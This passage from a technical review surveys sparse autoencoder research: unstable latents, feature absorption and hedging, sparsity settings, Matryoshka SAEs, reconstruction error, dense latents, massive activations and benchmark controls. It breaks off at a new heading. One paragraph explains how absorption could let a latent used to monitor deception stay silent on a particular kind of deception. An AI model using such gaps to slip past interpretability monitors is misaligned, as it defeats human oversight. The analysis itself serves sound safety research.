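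Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined latents that fail to recur across training runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each latent, the share of other runs that contained a close match. The average was about 0.75, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies differed in model, site and dictionary size. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none.

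Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing the stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable latents being active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44%). Of the labels for unstable latents, 39% mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases or broader meanings.

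As a group, the unstable latents occupied a region of activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and this region was similar from run to run, so they were not just noise. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane equally well, and the random seed may determine which pair the SAE learns. If so, when a latent is missing from a second run, the second SAE has often divided the same information differently.

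Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make dictionaries more stable by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly training the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained almost as much variance. But some latents became less reproducible during the extra training, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

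### How a general latent misses particular words

Splitting and seed dependence make it hard to say which dictionary is correct. Feature absorption is a more serious problem for dictionary users, because a latent that seems clear fails to activate on some cases its label covers.

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption by asking a model for the first letter of a word. This task works well because the model can do it and the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. None of the SAEs performed as well as the probes. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind published for the Gemma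 2 models.

One latent in layer 3 seems to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" is active instead. The component of its decoder direction along the probe's "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as the first latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

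Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the general feature, and the model was using it to identify the first letter.

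They turned this test into a measure in four steps:

1. Find the latent or group of latents that best represents a letter, so that an ordinary split does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

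The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe gets right. It probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is active but too weak. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers attention has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

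Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others that they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher absorption rates. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

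Changing the sparsity mostly replaces one kind of error with another. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely activated on words that began with a different letter, but they missed many that began with their own. At high L0, they missed fewer words but had more false activations.

### Why training rewards absorption

Let p be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a specific one, such as the word "short". Suppose p and c are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation for "short" is then p + c.

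With separate latents, this activation is 1·p + 1·c. With a merged latent, the decoder column must still have length one, so the column is (p + c)/√2 and the latent's strength is √2. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but their sparsity penalties differ.

| | Separate latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
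| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

To lower the penalty without adding reconstruction error, the general latent must not fire on "short" but must still fire on other words that start with "S". An encoder direction of p − c achieves this, since it gives 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. The merged latent can use √2·c as its encoder direction, which gives 0 on p and √2 on p + c. The dictionary then reconstructs both kinds of word perfectly at a lower penalty, but the general latent no longer fires on every word that starts with "S", because it skips "short".

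Training can reach this solution gradually. If the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of the general feature, the general latent has strength 1 − δ and the specific one √(1 + δ²). The total penalty, 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result without fixed decoder column lengths, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, a merged latent frees one of the k places for another latent that reduces the error, so the incentive is the same.

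The argument holds only if the specific feature never occurs without the general one. Chanin and colleagues tested it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent. The 50 dimensions had room for all four features, so superposition was not the cause. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial. The general latent had a strength of 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

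An inactive latent does not show that its concept is absent from the activation, because the concept may be present in full as part of a more specific latent's direction. People usually label latents by reading the excerpts that activate them most strongly, which does not reveal the problem. The excerpts that activate the "starts with S" latent do contain words that start with "S", and the errors are in text where the latent is inactive, which the labeller never sees. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues, which did not activate on the prefix "al-" while another latent did, may be an early example.

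For safety work, the cases where a latent fails to activate could matter more than the cases where it works as expected. If someone monitors a latent for deception, and the dictionary also has a latent for one particular kind of deception, the general latent may not activate on that kind. Switching off the general latent would also leave the concept in place wherever a specific latent has absorbed it. The method of Chanin and colleagues can find these failures, but it needs labelled examples of the concept, and SAEs were attractive partly because they need no labels.

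### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls feature hedging. When two features are correlated and the dictionary has room for only one of them, the latent for that feature also mixes in part of the other, because this reduces the squared error.

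One of their examples has a single latent whose encoder and decoder share the same direction. The general feature p occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with c on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along p, it misses c completely, and the average squared error is 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent is tilted about 17 degrees towards c and so represents neither feature exactly. With this tilt, it reconstructs p slightly less well but recovers part of c.

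When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one instead includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger L1 penalty can sometimes prevent positively correlated features from mixing, but it does not help when features are negatively correlated or when one implies the other.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
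| Gets worse when | The dictionary is larger | The dictionary is smaller |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | It is silent on some cases | Its direction includes part of another feature |

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new latents now captured, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance would produce. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

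In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. It had apparently been representing the general attribute together with part of its most common use. Chanin and colleagues expect some hedging in every SAE, because nearly all features in a language model probably correlate with some others and even very large dictionaries miss features.

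### Choosing the wrong number of active latents

A dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong directions if it allows too few active latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created synthetic activations from five perpendicular features, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its latents took on part of the fifth feature, with which they were correlated.

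A larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, shows why. At an L0 of 5, a dictionary of the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for a trained dictionary, whose latents were mixtures of features. When too few latents can be active for each input, a mixture captures more of the activation than any single true feature does.

This undermines the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with less error. At a low L0, this method would rank a perfect dictionary below a bad one. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but in these tests it left many latents correct, while setting it too low affected all of them.

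The true number of features in a language model's activations is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that does not depend on it. Latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar decoder directions. They therefore looked for the L0 with the lowest average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. In the synthetic tests, this was the true L0. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used a few latents also worked best near that L0. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, which would mean that their latents are mixtures.

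The check is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single correct value. In another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed worse, presumably because features differ in how easily their latents should activate. The earlier study of first letters found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer.

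A different remedy, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups and adjusts how often each group is active towards its own target frequency. In a synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, it recovered all 128 true features when the targets covered the features' real frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per token at k, recovered 98.4% when k was 20 and 23.4% when k was 50. Both methods can work almost perfectly if their settings match the data, but nobody knows the real frequencies of a language model's features.

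### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs attack absorption through the training loss. Bussmann and colleagues named them after Russian nesting dolls, because each SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside another. For Gemma 2 2B they used five, consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder calculates all the latents once, and BatchTopK selects the active ones as usual.
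2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and training records the squared error.
3. The decoder adds the contribution of the next group of latents, and training records the new error. This repeats until all 65,536 are included.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five errors.

The first latents contribute to all five reconstructions and must reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, so they tend to represent general features. Later latents can be more specific.

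The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the last. If the "short" latent absorbs the general feature, the general latent does not activate on "short", so the first reconstruction contains neither p nor c and has a squared error of ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the general latent stays active on "short", the first reconstruction lacks only c, and the error is 1. Absorption still makes the full dictionary sparser, but it now adds 1 to the error of every smaller dictionary that lacks the "short" latent.

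At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that was still active on the name.

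The direct drawbacks of the Matryoshka SAE are small. At the same L0, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. When the language model ran on the reconstructions, its predictions were somewhat worse than with other SAEs at low L0, but about as good at higher L0. Automated scores for the feature labels were similar to those for BatchTopK.

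Matryoshka SAEs have a less obvious drawback called hedging, in which the inner dictionaries mix correlated features because they are small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts a specific feature's direction from a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects would partly cancel. In a synthetic test with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result. For Gemma 2 2B, they made each dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one. This outperformed both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, and absorption remained low. They do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

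Nested training also does not guarantee that the same useful features will appear across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. Bussmann and colleagues reported large gains on two benchmarks that switch off selected latents and check whether this removes one concept without affecting others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that both are unreliable. When the benchmarks switched off 500 latents, scores fell as SAEs were trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four versions of Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the versions better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.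 Small reported gains from adjusting the design, including the weights on the inner dictionaries, are therefore hard to trust.

Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption score, and the score's drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is much larger than the differences the audit calls into question. The drop therefore remains the best evidence that nested training works. But the score covers only the first letters of words, and a low rate there does not show that latents for concepts that are harder to check, such as deception, have no gaps.

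## What the dictionary leaves unexplained

Splitting and absorption concern the part of an activation that a dictionary reconstructs. The rest is the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which no latent represents. Researchers call this error "dark matter" when it persists as dictionaries get larger.

### When a small error does large damage

Explained variance doesn't measure how much a direction affects the model's output. Suppose one direction holds 95% of the variance and has no effect on the output, while another holds 5% and determines the next token. An SAE that captures only the first direction explains 95% of the variance but loses the information that determines the next token.

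Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that comes close to this case. Gurnee's team built directions from how small changes in an activation affect which tokens the model produces. They split each vector for a particular concept into a part made from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they exchanged it for the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Exchanging the much larger remainder had this effect in 5% of trials. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

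Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. This raised the model's prediction loss as much as cutting its training compute by 90% would have. They could express the damage as compute because a language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases.

Explained variance can also rank dictionaries wrongly when researchers replace the activations at several layers with SAE reconstructions at once. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that learn only what is left of an activation after subtracting a linear prediction of it. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78 to 86% of the variance, less than ordinary SAEs did, but the model predicted text better with their reconstructions at several layers than with those from ordinary SAEs.

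Within a single design, the damage to the model's performance rises with the dictionary's error. For one layer of a small four-layer model, the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists three dictionaries that left 10%, 16% and 25% of the variance unexplained and recovered 96%, 90% and 84% of the loss. Gao and colleagues found a similarly regular relationship when they changed only the dictionary size. A lower error is therefore better when everything else is equal, but one cannot tell from the error alone how much of the model's behaviour is missing.

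### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula to the error, where n is the number of latents and k the number active per token:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n, so it sets a floor that no number of latents can lower. The formula gives these values:

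| Latents | Unexplained, k = 32 | Unexplained, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

These values are for fully trained dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained their largest one on 40 billion tokens but did not have the compute to finish. The formula also holds only for small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial when k approaches the number of dimensions. For the same k, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

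"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes the floor on reconstruction error as surprising, because an arbitrarily large dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. The paper suggests that part of each activation has little structure for a dictionary to learn. To see what this would look like, the researchers trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 Small's activations. The error on noise fell in proportion to n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary size, compared with about n^−0.26 for the real activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore cut the error by about 3% on noise and 16% on activations. A noisy component would bend the error curve as observed, but the experiment does not show that GPT-4's activations have one.

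### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several open models and passed them through published SAEs. They then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations. One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the original activation, and another predicted the whole error vector. They tested both on the remaining activations.

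The regressions predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. For the error vector, the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The shares for the vector are averages over coordinates, which Shi and colleagues point out is not quite the same as a share of the total error. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, neither prediction would work. The regression was also not just undoing shrinkage, because its predictions would then have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity to it was only about 0.5.

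The regression divides each activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + Bx + r

Here Bx is the linear error, which the regression can predict, and r is the remaining, nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. In other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, although few SAEs were available for comparison. Larger dictionaries also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

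Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and the labels of its latents scored about five percentage points lower. These differences are modest, but they suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. Both kinds of error still raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

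For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for the unexplained share is 0.186 + 2.708·m^(−0.317), where m is the number of latents. It gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. If the trend continues, a thousand times more latents than that would explain at most another three or four percentage points. The curve levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain.

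This extrapolation suggests that larger dictionaries will not remove the error at this layer if the training method and an L0 of about 60 stay the same. Allowing more active latents lowers the error, and a different training method might too, so the extrapolation does not prove that the error is irreducible. As Shi and colleagues note, nobody has derived the error floor from the theory of superposition.

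### Rare concepts

Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can represent. The error would then come from features the SAE has not learned, the dense part, and mistakes in the features it has learned.

Features that the SAE has not learned are the most plausible part of what the dictionary leaves unexplained. In Templeton and colleagues' coverage test, even the largest dictionary lacked latents for many London boroughs that the model could name. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, made a similar argument in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about individual coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which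 suggests at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary contained. Olah called these rare features "dark matter". They might make up most of the model's features and yet be impossible to find with existing methods.

The error's predictable length fits this explanation. Suppose the missing features are perpendicular and each has a fixed strength s_i when present. The squared length of the error is the sum of s_i² over the features present. A probe can compute this number exactly with a single direction, which is the sum of all the missing features' directions, each weighted by its s_i. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so this explanation would make the prediction good but imperfect, as it was. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict, which again suggests that the missing features are mostly in the linear part.

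### Circles and curves

A latent represents one direction, but some features seem to need several dimensions. Shi and colleagues summarise work by Engels and others, who found that language models represent days of the week, months and years as circles, each in a plane.

An SAE can represent a circle of weekdays with seven latents, one for each day. This is exact if the model uses only those seven points. But suppose the model represents midnight on Tuesday halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, an example of Olah's. The two days' directions are about 51 degrees apart, so the midpoint is about 26 degrees from each, and a single latent misses 19% of the midpoint's squared length. Two active latents can reconstruct the midpoint exactly, but the second latent counts against the sparsity budget, and neither latent's label would mention midnight.

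Curved families of activations raise the same problem in more dimensions. In one task, a model counts characters, and its activations move along a curve as the count rises. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on curved families in Llama 3.1 8B. According to Shi and colleagues, the results levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each family occupies. The latents divide the curve into many short pieces, so a researcher reading the latents one at a time could easily miss the curve.

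Circles and curves are good evidence that single directions are sometimes the wrong unit, but weaker evidence about what causes the reconstruction error. More latents can approximate a curve more and more closely, so curvature alone does not set a minimum error. Curvature also does not refute the view that models represent features linearly. Olah argues that what matters is that features add together and grow stronger by scaling, which can be true of a feature with several dimensions. A feature that occupies no small linear subspace would be a more serious problem. Engels and colleagues cite an example from small recurrent networks trained on synthetic data, but none from a language model.

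### Latents that are active on many tokens

SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are rarely active, yet many dictionaries contain latents active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Gao and colleagues noticed that the densest latents were often the same across GPT-2 Small dictionaries. One grew stronger later in the text and another was strongest near the start. Some dense latents also came in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, and the researchers thought these pairs were probably a failure of training.

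Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

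The opposite pairs occur because a latent's strength cannot be negative. An SAE therefore needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had an opposite partner.

Sun and colleagues explained several groups of dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is useful information on every token. Others make the model more or less likely to produce tokens starting with a particular letter. A few have little direct effect on which token is most likely but change how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens.

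One group of latents seems to have no fixed meaning. In one text, the two latents of a pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering towards one latent of such a pair often moved the model's continuation towards the idea it stood for in that text. For the most successful pairs, a language model judge found 2 to 5% of the results unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use these directions to keep track of the current topic, although they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. A fixed label would be wrong for a latent with no fixed meaning, even if the SAE reconstructed its direction perfectly.

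Dense latents represent the part of the dense signal that an SAE captures, and they use some of its sparsity budget on many tokens. A dense signal spread over too many directions would stay in the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a separate channel, without a sparsity limit, for a small number of dense directions.

### The encoder's quick approximation

An SAE's encoder chooses the latents in a single pass, and a slower search might find a better combination from the same dictionary. Gao and colleagues kept the encoder's choice of active latents but optimised their strengths for each activation. This noticeably improved the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The improvement was larger for ReLU dictionaries, which suffer from shrinkage, than for TopK dictionaries.

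Engels and colleagues also used the search to choose which latents to use, keeping the number of active latents the same. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error barely changed. The encoder's shortcut therefore accounts for only a small part of the unexplained variance.

This result complicates their account of the nonlinear error. They made artificial activations from an SAE's reconstructions and found that noise added to the SAE's output appeared mostly as nonlinear error. This suggested that nonlinear error in real SAEs comes from mistakes in the learned features. If so, most of those mistakes are probably in the dictionary's directions, which the search left unchanged. Absorption and hedging are plausible causes. The evidence is indirect, and the same test failed when they built the artificial activations from random vectors.

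### Massive activations

Explained variance can also be misleading because, in many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations give attention heads somewhere to attend when there is no useful information to move, and they carry little information about the text. Gao and colleagues found that the activation vector at the first token was more than ten times as long as those at other tokens in most layers of GPT-2 Small.

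*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines the effect on SAEs for ten models. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). If PC1's share of the variance is w and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ (total unexplained share) / (1 − w)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Total variance explained, the usual score, understated the error outside that component by a factor of about 890.

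PC1 also disrupts the dictionary. Let v be its direction and u any perpendicular unit vector. A single latent along v can reconstruct PC1, but so can two latents along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, because their u components cancel. TopK does not penalize activation strength, so if it allows more active latents than are needed, training does not favor the single latent, and each run produces a different combination. Switching off one latent breaks the cancellation and greatly worsens the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no match in another training run.

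The proposed remedy, a bypass, resembles the dense channel that Engels and colleagues had suggested but handles only one direction. It subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the bypass raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so the bypass does not solve the general problem of seed dependence.

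The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9% for the other models tested. Running a model on the reconstructions did up to 44% less damage than before. For every model, probing classifiers that used 20 latents gained or lost less than one percentage point on average over four text classification tasks.

The effect on published dictionaries depends on how their developers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside PC1 was only 2 to 5% higher than the reported error. It was about twice as high for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times as high for Qwen Scope, but Qwen Scope's gap almost vanished after the researchers removed extremely long activations, as Qwen's developers had done in training. Massive activations therefore explain some implausibly good scores but not most of the dark matter, since Engels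 and colleagues still found a large error after leaving out the first 200 tokens of every text.

### Claims that a model lacks a concept

The reconstruction error, the part of a model's activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained, matters much more for claims that the model does not represent a concept than for claims that it does. A researcher can support a claim that the model represents a concept with one latent that is active on the concept and has the expected effect on the output. The error may contain more of the same concept, but it can't invalidate that evidence. Claiming that the concept is absent requires ruling out every place it could be, including the error.

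A dictionary can have a good average reconstruction score and still miss rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the activation's variance when it is present. A dictionary that misses it completely loses 0.000005% of the total variance, which is too little to notice in the average. A larger dictionary does not provide an independent check, because larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens.

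The concept may also be in the reconstructed part without a latent of its own, either absorbed into a more specific latent or spread over several. Lamsiyah and colleagues list other reasons a search for a feature could fail: the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the dictionary may impose the wrong structure, the training text may contain too few examples, or the encoder may have failed to activate the right latent. Each problem has a different remedy, and an inactive latent is not enough to identify which problem occurred.

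Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, it is difficult to measure how often that latent fails to activate on text about the concept. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short pieces of text for their relevance to each of four concepts from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, so they could check whether the matching latents were active. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the sample contained too few relevant texts to give a result.

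## Whether standard scores separate learned features from random ones

Checking a single latent thoroughly takes a lot of labelled text, so researchers usually judge a whole dictionary by its average scores. They often treat a high average as evidence that the SAE has found features the language model learned in training. This conclusion needs a control, such as an SAE trained on a random network or an SAE with random parts. If the control scores nearly as well, the high average is weak evidence for this conclusion.

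### The scores in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses eight scores to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. It has become the standard suite of scores for SAEs.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model can use a latent's label to pick out the texts that activate it |
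| Sparse probing | How well a linear classifier can identify a concept, such as a profession, from the one, two or five latents most related to it |
| Feature absorption | How much of the information about a word's first letter is in latents other than the main ones for that letter |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there |
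| Unlearning | Whether suppressing selected latents makes the model worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others |

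SAEs that reconstructed activations well did not reliably do well on the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight scores. Larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and better labels, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR as dictionary size increased. The best L0 also differed from score to score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise against combining the scores into one number.

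The sparse probing evaluation included a simple baseline that picks coordinates of the residual stream instead of latents. It reached 0.65 accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, and every SAE clearly beat it. But this baseline is easy to beat, because the coordinates are arbitrary and there are only 2,304 to choose from.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

A stricter control is a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three random versions of each model:

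- a copy in which they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step

As a negative control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding at every occurrence, so the model had no consistent information about which token it was reading.

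Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and a fuzzing test scored the labels. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random models. The loss recovered metric cannot be used to compare them, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

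The scores differed most clearly in the smallest model, where labels for the random versions scored noticeably lower. The gap narrowed as model size increased. A sample of 100 latents per SAE could also be too small to detect a moderate difference. The result still undermines an argument that relies only on a high average label score.

Trained and random models differed more clearly in what their latents responded to. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is low if the latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. Entropy tended to be low in the random models, but in the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. Latents that responded to many tokens usually had poor labels in the random models, while some in the trained model had accurate labels.

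Examples from the random models show why their labels scored well. One latent was active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Another was active on "trainers", whether it meant tennis club staff or running shoes. Bricken and colleagues found the same kind of easily labelled single-token latents in their one-layer model with shuffled weights.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the input already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz + e, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths, the columns of D are the features' directions and e is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

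Wx = (WD)z + We

The sparse list z is unchanged and only the directions are different, so an SAE can find the same features as before.

The other explanation is that random layers make activations look sparse even if the input is not. The researchers passed structured data and Gaussian noise through a small random MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise, but afterward the difference was small. These tests make both explanations plausible, and the researchers leave open which matters more in transformers. Under the first explanation, the latents describe the text, while under the second, some of them may describe only the effect of the network's architecture.

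Under either explanation, SAEs could still find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim otherwise. The entropy results suggest that SAEs do find more, but that the average label score does not measure it.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

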